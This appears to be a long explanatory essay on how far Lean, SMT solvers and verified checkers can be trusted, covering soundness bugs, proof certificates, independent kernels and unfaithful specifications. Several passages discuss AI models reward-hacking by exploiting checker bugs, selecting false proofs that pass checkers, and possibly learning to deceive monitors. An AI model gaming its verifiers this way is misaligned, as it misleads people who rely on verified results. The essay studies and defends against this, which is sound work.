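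The OpenAI bugs are harder to classify because no public account establishes whether OpenAI found them all on purpose. Lean's developers credit adversarial testing, which suggests a deliberate search. Max says it is unclear whether some instead emerged through reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward without doing the intended task.

There is good reason to expect such cases. Developers can train a model to write proofs by rewarding it whenever Lean accepts one. A false proof that Lean accepts because of a bug earns the same reward as a genuine proof, so training would reinforce whatever behaviour produced it. Max argues that this kind of training regularly produces models that cheat and sees no reason why Lean would be an exception. The authors warn that if training also rewards a model for getting past the systems that monitor it, the model may become able to deceive many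 people.

Max and Thomas have bet $256 on whether, within a year of the article, someone will publish a flawed AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result that passes comparator. For Max to win, at least two experienced Lean programmers must examine the proof, and the flaw must still take at least 48 hours to find. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a statement that differs subtly from the intended one. The Collatz disproof was public for three days before Gopinathan reported the bug, but according to the article, anyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could tell that it was cheating.

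Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms, also expects more soundness bugs and more cheating by AI systems, but thinks experts will spot the cheating quickly. An exploit has to do something unusual, and Lean offers many ways to inspect a proof. For example, if someone writes the bad Collatz definition as ordinary source code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. Investigators can also study an exported proof without running any of the author's code.

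This argument is convincing for a short proof. Thomas concedes that a small exploit hidden in a very large proof is "a completely different story", and very large proofs already exist. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, De Moura (2026) mentions a Lean project with more than 50 million lines. A text search might still find the suspicious commands in a project that size, but only if the searcher knows what to look for.

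Lean's developers have stopped assuming that users are well intentioned. Since October, Lean has come with several extra kernels, some of them formally verified, and a command that rechecks a project with all of them. When de Moura introduced these tools, he said that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in Lean, including its kernel.

Readers of AI-generated mathematics have been slower to adjust. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which came with Lean code. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a November post on Kevin Buzzard's blog, Xena argues that Lean code provides important evidence, but that readers need to run some tests on it first if an AI system wrote it. Xena rejects two common reactions to the remaining papers. Some people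 assume that every paper with Lean code must be correct, and others think that soundness bugs and reward hacking have made a Lean check nearly worthless. As of 12 November, nobody had systematically run such tests on OpenAI's papers.

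## Why is an SMT solver's answer harder to trust?

When Lean accepts a false proof, someone can still run another checker on that proof. Much verified software has no such proof. Programmers write it with Dafny, F* or Verus, which let them put specifications next to their code and use an SMT solver for most of the proving. An SMT solver is a program that automatically decides whether logical formulas about things like numbers and arrays can be satisfied. The best known are Z3 and cvc5.

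### From a program to a formula

In Dafny, the function that returns the larger of two numbers looks like this:

```
method Larger(a: int, b: int) returns (r: int)
  ensures a <= r && b <= r && (r == a || r == b)
{
  if a <= b { r := b; } else { r := a; }
}
```

The line that begins with `ensures` is the specification. Dafny translates the program and its specification into formulas (verification-condition generation) and then has the solver look for a counterexample. Here, that means integers a, b and r that meet three conditions at once:

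- If a ≤ b, then r = b.
- If a > b, then r = a.
- r is less than a, or less than b, or different from both.

The first two conditions describe the program, and the last one negates the specification. No integers meet all three, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" and Dafny accepts the program without the author writing a proof.

The solver cannot follow a loop through an unknown number of passes, so the author supplies an invariant, a statement that holds at the start of every pass. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Verus function that goes through a list of integers and keeps an upper bound. The invariant is that the bound is at least as large as every element so far. Verus has the solver check three things separately: whether the invariant holds when the loop starts, whether each pass preserves it, and whether it implies the specification when the loop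 ends. A simplified query for the second check fits in 27 lines, but the real query has about 6,000 because Verus adds axioms for vectors and other standard constructs.

Someone who relies on the result has to trust the translation, the axioms and the solver. Z3 has 519,367 lines of code and cvc5 has 358,294, not counting comments and tests. Each is more than 70 times as long as nanoda, the independent Lean checker.

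### Evidence for one answer only

Suppose `Larger` mistakenly returns a in both cases. The solver answers "satisfiable" and can give an example, such as a = 0, b = 1 and r = 0. Anyone can put those numbers into the conditions and see that the program is wrong. "Unsatisfiable" comes with no example, because it means that none exists. If that answer is wrong, the verifier accepts a faulty program and nobody has an example to test. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) points out that many security analyses depend on this kind of answer, since their strongest results show that something doesn't exist, such as an attack on a protocol or a leak through timing.

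A solver can fill this gap with a proof certificate, a record of its reasoning that a simpler program can check. The easiest case is a SAT solver, which handles only variables that are true or false. (SMT solvers usually contain one.) Take these three clauses:

1. a or b
2. (not a) or b
3. not b

The resolution rule combines two clauses when one contains a variable and the other contains its negation. It removes that variable and joins what is left. Two steps give a contradiction:

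- Clauses 1 and 2 give clause 4, which is just b. If a is false, clause 1 requires b, and if a is true, clause 2 does.
- Clauses 4 and 3 give clause 5, which is empty. No assignment can satisfy an empty clause, so the original three clauses contradict each other.

In the certificate format LRAT, with a as variable 1 and b as variable 2, the whole proof takes two lines:

```
4 2 0 1 2 0
5 0 4 3 0
```

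Each line of an LRAT proof gives the number of the new clause, its contents, and the earlier clauses that justify it. The checker looks up those clauses and confirms the step without searching, and several groups have written LRAT checkers small enough to verify formally. The related format DRAT leaves out the justifications, so its checker has to search for them.

Unverified certificate checkers can be wrong too. Without clause 3, the example is satisfiable, because b can be true. Yet Philipp found that lrat-check, which comes with the tool drat-trim, accepted a one-line "proof" that clauses 1 and 2 contradict each other. The line asserted the empty clause without justification. Someone had already reported this bug and proposed a fix. Drat-trim itself read the number -010 as octal, which turned it into -8, and wrongly found a contradiction between two clauses about different variables.

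### What fuzzing has found

Fuzzing tests a program with huge numbers of generated inputs. *Who Verifies the Verifiers?* (the 2020 paper presenting a verified SAT solver, not Regehr's essay of the same title) reports that fuzzing in 2010 found bugs in many leading SAT solvers, including soundness bugs. Since 2016, the main track of the annual SAT Competition has required certificates for "unsatisfiable" answers.

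Several groups began fuzzing SMT solvers around 2020, mainly Z3 and CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5. A fuzzer can produce formulas easily, but it also needs a way to check the solver's answers. Semantic fusion, which Winterer, Zhang and Su published in 2020, merges two formulas that are both satisfiable or both unsatisfiable into a new formula with the same status. OpFuzz swaps operators in existing formulas, for example < for ≤, and compares the answers of different solvers. STORM, presented in *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing* (2020), also alters existing formulas and needs no access to the solver's code. According to Philipp, solver fuzzing has found dozens of soundness bugs, most of them in Z3.

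Language models then made it easier to test new features. In *Once4All* (Sun, Yang and Zhou, 2025), GPT-4 read the solvers' documentation and wrote programs that generate formulas. The fuzzer inserted the results into the structure of formulas that had triggered bugs before. From about ten million tests, the team reported 45 bugs in Z3 and cvc5. The developers had confirmed 43 and fixed 40 by the time of the paper. Of the 45 bugs, 35 were crashes, six were "satisfiable" answers with an example that did not satisfy the formula, and only four were soundness bugs, three in Z3 and one in cvc5. Three of the Z3 bugs had been there for more than six years.

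When one solver answers "satisfiable" and another answers "unsatisfiable" for the same formula, the fuzzer tests the first solver's example. If the example satisfies the formula, the other solver has a soundness bug. But if both solvers wrongly answer "unsatisfiable", the fuzzer misses the error. In most of the 24-hour comparison runs by Sun and colleagues, fuzzers also reached less than half of the solvers' code, partly because the default settings leave many features off.

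In 2026, Philipp had AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, build verified certificate checkers, and used these and other tools to test solvers. Z3 wrongly answered "unsatisfiable" when asked whether there is a subset B of {0, 1, 2, 3} that contains 0 and whose union with itself has four elements. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} meets all three conditions. Z3 made this error with its default settings, even in a build that included recent fixes for finite sets. Two less common Z3 settings gave wrong answers about integer division. Boolector and an older version of Bitwuzla, two solvers that specialise in fixed-width numbers, misread definitions that a formula makes simultaneously. Philipp reported three defects to Z3's maintainers on 18 November, and they closed all three reports within three days, two with a fix.

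None of these bugs affected the Verus queries that Philipp checked, because Verus does not generate formulas about finite sets or use the faulty settings. Shah and colleagues also describe program verifiers as using only a narrow part of solvers' features. An ordinary Verus user is therefore in less danger than the number of solver bugs suggests. That number is a better guide for someone who accepts formulas from an untrusted author, because the author can choose to use the rare features.

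### When the solver answers the wrong question

A correct solver doesn't help if the verifier sends it the wrong formula. Irfan, Porncharoenwase and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Dafny (Experience Paper)*, tested this step in the Dafny verifier with about 100,000 random programs a day over three months. The programs took no input and had no loops or recursion, so each could run in only one way. The team's tool ran each program, recorded the values, and used them to write specifications known to be true or false for that program. Dafny would have a soundness bug if it accepted a false one.

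Dafny's developers confirmed 31 bugs, 11 of them in the verifier. Eight of those made Dafny reject correct programs, and three were soundness bugs. The direct search for soundness bugs found none of these, but the team found two while testing Dafny's compilers and one while describing the language formally. In one case, Dafny accepted a program that created an array without giving its length, and the C# code it generated did not compile. This failure is fairly harmless, but the tests left out loops and changes to objects in memory, where the translation is more complicated.

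Later releases show that those parts have bugs too. Dafny's *Releases* page lists a soundness fix in version 4.6.0. Ecosyste.ms, which mirrors the release notes, lists four more in version 4.9.1 and two in 4.11.0. One of the bugs fixed in 4.9.1 made the verifier assume that an object already had certain properties while the program was still constructing it. One of the fixes in 4.11.0 restricts an axiom about memory to functions that read memory. As in a proof assistant, contradictory axioms would let the verifier accept anything.

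Verus has similar problems. Philipp knows of three soundness bugs in the version of 30 October 2026. Two let a recursive type escape the check that should rule out contradictory types, and the third makes Verus treat two different bit-shift expressions as equal. An author can use any of them to get Verus to accept a false statement without an `assume` command or any other bypass. Z3 still answers correctly, because the formula it receives is unsatisfiable, so a certificate for its answer would be valid.

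A solver can also solve the wrong problem. Sundance, the solver that Shah and colleagues built for program verification, produces a proof with every "unsatisfiable" answer. In their evaluation, they checked all of these proofs, and every check succeeded except one that timed out. But Philipp gave Sundance a script that temporarily assumed x = 1, withdrew the assumption, and then assumed x = 2. Sundance ignored the withdrawal, answered "unsatisfiable", and proved that x cannot be both 1 and 2. A verified LRAT checker accepted the proof, which was correct but concerned a different problem. To catch this error, a checker has to read the original script itself and confirm that the proof uses only assumptions still in force.

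One remedy is to prove the translation correct. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2026) does this for a subset of Dafny that includes recursion, while loops and arrays. Dafny's standard verifier has no such proof.

### What certificates cost

An SMT certificate has to justify more than resolution steps. The solver rewrites the formula before it starts searching. During the search, it applies general statements to particular cases and adds facts from arithmetic, for example that x cannot be both above and below zero. Each of these steps needs a rule that the checker implements.

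Z3 has its own proof format, which Shah and colleagues describe as coarse-grained and incomplete. Cvc5 offers several formats, including Alethe and CPC. The Carcara checker reads Alethe. CPC covers more theories and has two checkers, Ethos in C++ and Logos in Lean. Sundance uses eDRAT, in which a SAT checker can handle the resolution steps and specialised checkers handle the facts from arithmetic and other theories. *Extending DRAT to SMT* (2024) found that eDRAT slowed cvc5 down much less than cvc5's other formats did.

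The computation needed to produce proofs varies widely. Shah and colleagues ran the solvers on 4,086 Verus queries, 11,674 Dafny queries and 3,195 F* queries, with a 60-second limit per query. The table shows how many each solver settled.

| Solver | Verus | Dafny | F* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 without proofs | 99.8% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Z3 with proofs | 97.7% | 66.5% | 97.7% |
| cvc5 with proofs | 95.3% | 69.8% | 54.9% |
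| Sundance with proofs | 90.2% | 73.7% | 56.7% |

The comparison between solvers favours Z3, because every query came from a project that its developers had already verified with Z3. Comparing the two Z3 rows with each other avoids this bias. Turning on proofs made almost no difference for F*, but for Dafny, Z3 failed to settle nearly a third of the queries it could otherwise settle. A Dafny team would have to rewrite a lot of working code to get those proofs.

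Another option is to replay the solver's proof inside a proof assistant, so that its kernel checks every step. *Lean-SMT* (2025) does this for cvc5 in Lean. It verified 15,271 of 21,595 proofs, or 71%, while Ethos verified 98% of nearly the same set. Lean-SMT relies only on Lean's kernel for soundness, whereas a user of Ethos has to trust Ethos itself and the file that defines cvc5's proof rules. Lachnitt, Fleury and colleagues similarly connected cvc5 to Isabelle, which can now check proofs for problems written in SMT-LIB, the solvers' standard input language.

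Philipp shows that full coverage is possible for at least some code. The agents extended Z3 to write certificates, and the new checkers accepted all 3,726 queries from 20 Verus projects. They also confirmed that each query matched Verus's own intermediate version of the program. This took 1,345 seconds on top of the 1,405 for Verus itself, roughly doubling the total time. However, the projects were the three checkers and 17 small examples, and the certificate format was designed for what they needed. Philipp does not claim the same coverage for other people's code. The earlier translation step, from Rust to the intermediate version, also remains unchecked, and it contains the three known Verus bugs.

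Shah and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that program verifiers do not check solver proofs, so someone who runs Dafny, F* or Verus in the ordinary way trusts the solver completely. EverCrypt, a cryptographic library written in F*, lists the solver Z3 in its trusted base. The developers of ARMOR, a verified program for checking internet security certificates, chose Agda instead, partly to avoid depending on a solver.

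Lean's `bv_decide` is an exception. According to the Lean Language Reference, this tactic turns questions about fixed-width numbers into SAT problems and checks the SAT solver's certificate with a verified checker. But the checker runs as compiled code, so the user has to trust Lean's compiler, as with `native_decide`.

AI systems that write verified code mostly follow the usual practice. Philipp notes that existing pipelines trust the verifier and its solver and use none of the certificate tools. Training a model against Verus could therefore reward it for exploiting bugs in Z3, just as training against Lean could reward it for exploiting bugs in the kernel.

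## Can other checkers, or a proof, vouch for the checker?

Lean users can recheck a proof with other programs. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, 17 million lines long. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct one day later. By then, people had checked it with Lean's official kernel, several independent checkers in different programming languages, and con-leche and con-ron, two checkers that come with formal proofs of their own.

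### Rechecking a proof outside Lean

To recheck a proof, someone compiles it and runs an export program, which writes a text file of numbered entries for names, universe levels, expressions, and the definitions and theorems built from them. For `larger_correct`, the file would contain the function, the statement, the two-case proof and everything in Lean's library that they use. The second checker starts with nothing and checks the entries in order, as the kernel did. A tool such as comparator then confirms that the theorem in the file is the one the reader asked about.

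The recheck runs none of the author's tactics or metaprograms. Joachim Breitner, in a Zulip Chat Archive thread (2026), called this setting a "nice safe walled garden", where the only question is whether a text file contains a good proof. The files are large (Mathlib's export is 5.9 GB and 112 million lines, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*), but rechecking is quick. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that nanoda accepted the full export of Alpöge's proof in under 28 minutes.

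Since version 4.35.0, Lean has included the command `lake check`, which does the export and runs the official kernel on the result in a sandbox that limits what the process can do to the rest of the computer. The `--paranoid` option also runs nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, plus a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted, instead of continuing to a wrong answer.

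These five kernels represent at most three separate designs. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that lean4lean derives directly from the official C++ kernel and probably shares some of its bugs. Con-ron is a translation of con-leche.

### What a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers each accept 1% of a set of bad proofs. If their failures are independent, 1% of 1% of those proofs, or 1 in 10,000, will get past both.

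Now suppose that a tenth of each checker's failures have a shared cause, such as a misleading passage in the guide that both programmers followed. Both checkers then fail together on 0.1% of the bad proofs. Each also fails on another 0.9% for unrelated reasons, and those failures coincide on about 0.008%. The pair therefore misses about 0.108% of bad proofs, or 1 in 925. That is more than ten times the rate if all their failures were independent, and almost all of it comes from the shared cause, so a third checker with the same misunderstanding would hardly help.

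The best-known evidence on such overlaps comes from Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Working separately from the same specification, students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified missile-defence problem. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million random inputs. The versions were individually very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, far more than would be expected if they failed independently. Some programmers had made the same mistake in the same difficult part of the problem. For example, several assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles to limited precision was as good as comparing the angles themselves.

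Something similar happens with Lean checkers. Lean Kernel Arena tests its entries on 97 invalid proofs and ranks them first by how many they wrongly accept. In late November 2026, 27 entries accepted none and nine accepted at least one. Six of those nine, including programs in Rust, C++, Fortran and Lean, accepted the same invalid proof. Some of the six are variants of one another, but together they come from four projects. Judging by its name, the test combines nested data types with the rule that all proofs of a statement are equal, a difficult part of Lean's logic.

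The leading checkers, including the official kernel and nanoda, rejected all 97. Many of the tests came from earlier bugs, so a perfect score mainly means that a checker does not repeat known mistakes. Lean Kernel Arena's *always-decline* describes a test that reproduces a memory fault in the official kernel and also targets kernels that closely follow that kernel's logic.

### Proofs selected to pass

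Neither 1 in 10,000 nor 1 in 925 applies if the author selected the proof because it passed both checkers. A checker gives the same answer every time it reads the same file, so its failures are not random. The 1% is how often bad proofs of a certain kind happen to trigger one of the checker's flaws, and an author who learns from the checker's answers can change that rate.

If an AI system generates 10,000 unrelated bad proofs and keeps any that pass both checkers, the chance that at least one passes is 63% in the independent case and above 99.99% with the shared cause. The reader sees only the proofs that both checkers accepted. A system that can read the checkers' source code may need far fewer attempts. The Collatz disproof, for instance, combined separate flaws in two checkers.

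This danger is still mostly theoretical for Lean. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked. But a developer who trains a model on the answers of all five kernels in `lake check --paranoid` trains it to pass all five. A checker is more useful as an audit if the developer keeps it out of training.

### Proving a checker correct

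A verified checker has a formal proof that it accepts only valid proofs. That formal proof covers inputs nobody has tested, including those an attacker might choose.

Jared Davis's Milawa, an early example, reduces trust in a complicated prover to trust in a simple one. According to *A self-verifying theorem prover* (2009), Milawa has 11 levels. Level 1 accepts only the most basic steps of logic, and people can establish that it is sound by reading it. Each higher level accepts new kinds of steps, which makes proofs shorter. To justify the higher levels, Davis did the following:

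1. Davis used Level 11, without yet trusting it, to prove that whenever any level accepts a proof of a statement, a Level 1 proof of that statement exists.
2. A program translated these results downwards, so that Level 1 could check the proof about Level 2, Level 2 could check the proof about Level 3, and so on.

Someone who trusts Level 1 of Milawa can trust Level 2, and so on up to Level 11. Magnus Myreen and Davis later used HOL4 to verify Milawa down to its machine code.

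Candle does the same for HOL Light, a prover people already used. Its developers proved in HOL4 that every theorem Candle produces is true in the standard set-theoretic meaning of the logic. They compiled Candle with CakeML, a verified compiler, so the proof also covers the machine code.

Rocq and Lean have larger logics, which makes verification harder. The MetaRocq project (formerly MetaCoq) defined much of Rocq's logic inside Rocq and verified a type checker for it. The project assumes that every well-typed computation ends and that the termination check is correct, even though Rocq has had a serious bug in that check.

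Lean4lean shows how a partial proof can miss a bug. Carneiro wrote it in Lean so that people could prove things about it, and proved parts of it correct. In August 2026, de Moura noted that the consistency proof did not yet cover inductive types, which are data types defined by listing their constructors. The Collatz bug was in the official kernel's handling of inductive types, and lean4lean had inherited it. De Moura expected that finishing the proof would have exposed the bug. By December, according to Breitner, there were rumours that AI had finished the remaining theory, but nobody had published it.

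### What Gödel's theorem rules out

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency if its rules are mechanically checkable and it can express basic arithmetic. Lean therefore cannot prove outright that its own logic is free of contradiction. Such a proof would not be reassuring anyway, because an inconsistent system could prove the same thing.

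People who verify checkers get round this by proving something slightly different. Milawa's theorem is that the higher levels agree with Level 1, not that Level 1 is consistent. In 2006 John Harrison used HOL Light, which he wrote, to prove that its logic is consistent without the axiom that an infinite set exists. He also proved the full logic consistent, but had to add a stronger axiom to do so. MetaRocq relies instead on the assumption that computations end, which implies that Rocq's logic is consistent.

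For Lean, the extra assumption is that ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, remains consistent when one adds any finite number of inaccessible cardinals. Carneiro showed that Lean is consistent if this holds. Inaccessible cardinals are infinities so large that the usual ways of building sets can't reach them from below. Lean needs them because each of its universe levels has to be closed under similar operations. ZFC cannot prove that they exist, but set theorists have worked with them for decades without finding a contradiction, so they are a much less likely source of trouble than a programming mistake.

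### Con-leche and its proof

Breitner did not want to wait for lean4lean, and in July 2026 first asked Claude for a checker that would justify each of its steps as it ran. Whenever it simplified an expression, it would also prove, in a small set-theoretic system, that the original and simplified expressions represent the same set. Whenever it found an expression's type, it would prove that the expression's set is a member of the type's set. The program handled a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra work made it too slow, and Breitner abandoned it.

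Con-leche has one proof that covers every run. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof, under what de Moura calls "heavy supervision" by Breitner at the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. The proof shows that every collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In such a model, each statement corresponds to a set, and each proof of the statement to a member of that set. False corresponds to the empty set, so a collection with such a model cannot contain a proof of False.

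The theorem assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, which is only partly circular, even though that kernel's bugs were the reason for writing con-leche. A kernel bug that could otherwise affect any future proof would now have to affect this one, which other programs can recheck as often as people like. Lean Kernel Arena's test files include a 669 MB export named con-leche. Nanoda and most of the other leading entries accept it, as does con-leche, although its own approval adds little. If the file includes the consistency proof, as its name and size suggest, the proof no longer depends on the official kernel alone.

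To rely on the theorem, a person has to read its statement and the definitions behind it, but not Claude's proof or the checking algorithm. Those definitions include how the formalisation represents Lean expressions and what it means for them to have a model. The reader also has to trust any code that the theorem doesn't cover, such as a routine that loads the file or prints the verdict. De Moura says that Arthur Adjedj is working on simpler kernels, partly to make a kernel's specification easier to validate.

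A checker that rejected every proof would also satisfy the theorem, so tests have to show that con-leche is useful. In Lean Kernel Arena, it accepted 144 of 150 valid files, including Mathlib, and declined the other six. It rejected 94 of the 97 invalid files and declined the other three. It checked Mathlib in about half the official kernel's computing time.

### The compiler underneath

Con-leche's theorem is about source code, but computers run compiled code. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson described how a compiler could make this difference dangerous:

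1. An attacker changes a compiler so that when it compiles the login program, it inserts a secret password.
2. The attacker adds a second change. When the compiler compiles its own source code, it inserts both changes into the new compiler.
3. The attacker compiles the compiler once and then removes both changes from the source.

The source code of both programs is now clean, but every new compiler built with the old one still contains the attack. Neither reading the source nor proving something about it would reveal the attack. A similar attack on Lean could make a compiled checker accept one particular false theorem. In October 2023, Vincent Beffara asked in a thread in the Zulip Chat Archive (2023) whether anyone wanted to implement Thompson's idea in Lean 4.

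Ordinary compiler and runtime bugs are more likely than sabotage, and con-ron, a Rust version of con-leche, addresses them. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used Aeneas, which Lean's website describes as a tool that translates Rust programs into proof assistants, to prove that the Rust version follows con-leche's algorithm. De Moura argues that the Lean and Rust compilers are very unlikely to have the same bug. Con-ron also does not use Lean's runtime, so it protects against bugs like the reference-counting bug from August. But it relies on the same algorithm and consistency theorem as con-leche, so it offers no protection if people have misunderstood what that theorem says.

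David A. Wheeler's diverse double-compiling can detect Thompson's attack. An investigator compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the builds are reproducible and the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the final file is identical to the one the suspect compiler produces when it compiles its own source. Candle relies instead on a proof by CakeML's developers that their compiler's machine code is correct. That proof still depends on HOL4, the compiler that built HOL4, and the hardware.

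### Small kernels or many kernels

Paulson and de Moura disagree about which defence deserves the effort. Paulson compares stored proofs to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere. The extra weight makes the first car break down, and then the spare doesn't work either. Paulson would keep the kernel tiny and derive everything else from it, following the example of HOL Light and HOL4.

Even numbers illustrate such a derivation. Two rules define them: 0 is even, and n + 2 is even whenever n is. Lean's kernel has built-in code that turns rules like these into a new type with its own recursion principle. Isabelle turns them into an operation that takes a set S and returns 0 together with n + 2 for every n in S. It defines the even numbers as the smallest set this operation leaves unchanged, and proves the usual induction principle as an ordinary theorem, so Isabelle's kernel checks every step.

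De Moura considers an attacker who can bypass everything in Lean that runs before the kernel. The kernel must therefore check the finished proof in a separate process, which requires a stored proof. LCF-style systems are weaker against such an attacker. HOL Light relies on the programming language OCaml to protect its type of theorems, but OCaml has an unchecked conversion that a hostile author could use to turn any statement into a "theorem". Candle prevents this because its soundness proof covers any code the user runs.

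The events of 2026 support de Moura's view that a second checker rejects bad proofs. Lean had nine publicly explained flaws that could make its official kernel accept a false proof, not counting the string-function flaw, which was outside the kernel. Exporting the proof and checking it with an up-to-date nanoda would have stopped eight of them. The exception was the faulty test for statements, which `--paranoid` mode would probably have caught because it also runs lean4lean.

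Paulson has a stronger case when he doubts that second checkers reveal bugs. De Moura argues in his slides, *Lean*, that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. Yet people found the nine flaws by looking for them, usually with AI, and none was found because two kernels disagreed about a proof written in good faith. Tassi's discovery with coqchk in 2014 is the closest to an exception. This is only weak evidence against second checkers, because kernels can disagree over a flaw only if somebody submits a proof that uses it, and honest proofs almost never do.

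Paulson's remedy would have prevented fewer of the nine. By a generous count, four involved features that HOL systems derive outside the kernel. Three of these exploited the built-in treatment of data types, and one exploited the built-in numbers. Any kernel for Lean's logic would still need to check universe levels and free variables, and even a small kernel can run on a faulty runtime. HOL Light and HOL4 have good records, but the best-documented AI searches of 2026 concerned Lean and Rocq, so nobody knows how well the HOL systems would have withstood the same scrutiny.

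In practice, the two sides are moving closer together. Lean-inductive-models, which remains from Breitner's abandoned checker, builds any Lean data type from five basic ones and proves the necessary rules as theorems. This is essentially what Paulson recommends, done for Lean. Paulson calls Candle "the ultimate" option for soundness, and de Moura now distributes verified kernels with Lean.

Paulson's complaint about the size of stored proofs is also becoming more relevant. De Moura reports that people are proposing mathematical libraries of over a billion lines and that the current way of using external kernels cannot handle them. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines and a 5.9 GB export, so at the same ratio a billion lines would produce an export of about 2.4 terabytes. Lean's developers are working on more compact files and on ways to recheck only what has changed.

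## How can a valid proof establish the wrong thing?

Extra kernels and verified kernels help answer Pollack's first question, "Is it a theorem?" They don't help answer "What theorem is it?", because every kernel starts from the same formal statement and can't check it against what it was meant to say. Every sound kernel will accept a flawless proof of an unfaithful specification.

### Specifications that ask for too little

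Without the clause that requires the result to equal a or b, the specification of `larger` lets Lean certify addition as a way to find the larger of two numbers:

```
theorem sum_correct (a b : Nat) :
  a ≤ a + b ∧ b ≤ a + b :=
  ⟨Nat.le_add_right a b, Nat.le_add_left b a⟩
```

This is a weak specification, meaning that unwanted behaviour also satisfies it. Which unwanted programs satisfy it depends on details that are easy to overlook. In the Dafny version, a and b can be negative, so a + b fails (−1 + 0 is less than 0), but |a| + |b| still passes.

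A vacuous specification holds trivially, often because its assumptions can never all be true. Suppose an author keeps all three clauses but adds the assumptions a < b and b < a. Together they imply a < a, which is false, so any conclusion follows. Every function now meets the specification, including one that always returns 0. The contradiction is easy to see here, but in a long specification the conflicting assumptions may be hundreds of lines apart.

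Something similar happens when a specification requires only that the program's result be correct if it finishes. A program that runs forever meets that requirement.

### Familiar symbols with unexpected meanings

A statement can also look right and mean something else. Sonny built seven tiny Lean files for *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* and ran the same checks on each. One file contains a genuine proof that 2 + 2 = 4, and the table covers the other six. Sonny configured the checker nanoda to accept only Lean's three standard axioms.

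| Trick | Apparent result | Lean's list of axioms | leanchecker | nanoda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new axiom | 2 + 2 = 5 | Includes the new axiom | Accepts | Rejects |
| The placeholder `sorry` | 2 + 2 = 5 | Includes the placeholder's axiom | Accepts | Rejects |
| A number system that contains only 0 | 2 + 2 = 5 | One standard axiom | Accepts | Accepts |
| A redefined plus sign | 2 + 2 = 5 | None | Accepts | Accepts |
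| A faulty definition of "prime" | 1 is prime | One standard axiom | Accepts | Accepts |
| Kernel check switched off | 2 + 2 = 5 | None | Rejects | Rejects |

In the one-number system, every numeral stands for 0, so "2 + 2 = 5" means 0 + 0 = 0. The redefined plus sign adds an extra 1. The faulty definition omits the requirement that a prime be at least 2. To catch any of these three, somebody has to read the statement and the definitions it uses.

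The new axiom is easier to catch because it appears in the axiom list, even though kernels accept axioms by design. An axiom can be unwanted without being false. Mathematicians accept the axiom of choice, but it can be used to prove that something exists without giving a way to compute it, so a programmer who wants an algorithm from a proof might refuse it. The list can also change without anyone editing the theorem. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes eight theorems on that website whose lists gained the axiom of choice under Lean 4.36.0 because the new release found a different proof of a routine fact about equality.

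Library conventions are harder to spot because nobody has redefined anything. A Lean function normally has to return a value for every input, so libraries pick one where ordinary mathematics has none. Subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Suppose a bank requires that no withdrawal take an account below zero, and an author writes this as balance − withdrawal ≥ 0. If both are natural numbers, the formula holds for every withdrawal, even a million from an account that contains ten. The author should have written withdrawal ≤ balance.

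### Why a false statement is easier to notice than a weak one

In the November post on Xena, Kevin Buzzard gives a plausible but wrong Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but will not accept a proof of it unless Lean has a soundness bug. Anyone who tries to prove it will get stuck, and will probably soon find the counterexample.

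Proving a statement does not reveal that it is too weak. If the intended theorem implies the weaker statement, any proof of the theorem also yields a proof of the weaker statement. The weaker statement may even be provable when the intended theorem is false.

Automated proving makes this problem worse because statements that are too weak tend to be easier to prove. Suppose an AI system translates 1,000 theorems into Lean, and 900 of the translations are faithful, 50 are false and 50 are too weak. A prover then proves 30% of the faithful statements, 90% of the weak ones and none of the false ones. That leaves 270 faithful theorems and 45 weak ones, so the share of weak statements rises from 5% of the translations to 14% of the proved results.

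False statements can still cause trouble. Someone hoping to refute Fermat's Last Theorem could "disprove" Buzzard's version with a single counterexample. Any theorem that assumes Buzzard's version is vacuous. And when a problem has been open for decades, people expect a proof to be hard to find, so a false translation may go unnoticed for some time.

By the same reasoning, a proof can be evidence that its own statement is right. In October, the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. These include definitions of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptions that fit no general pattern. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked those definitions carefully. He writes that by far the strongest evidence that the statement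 is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

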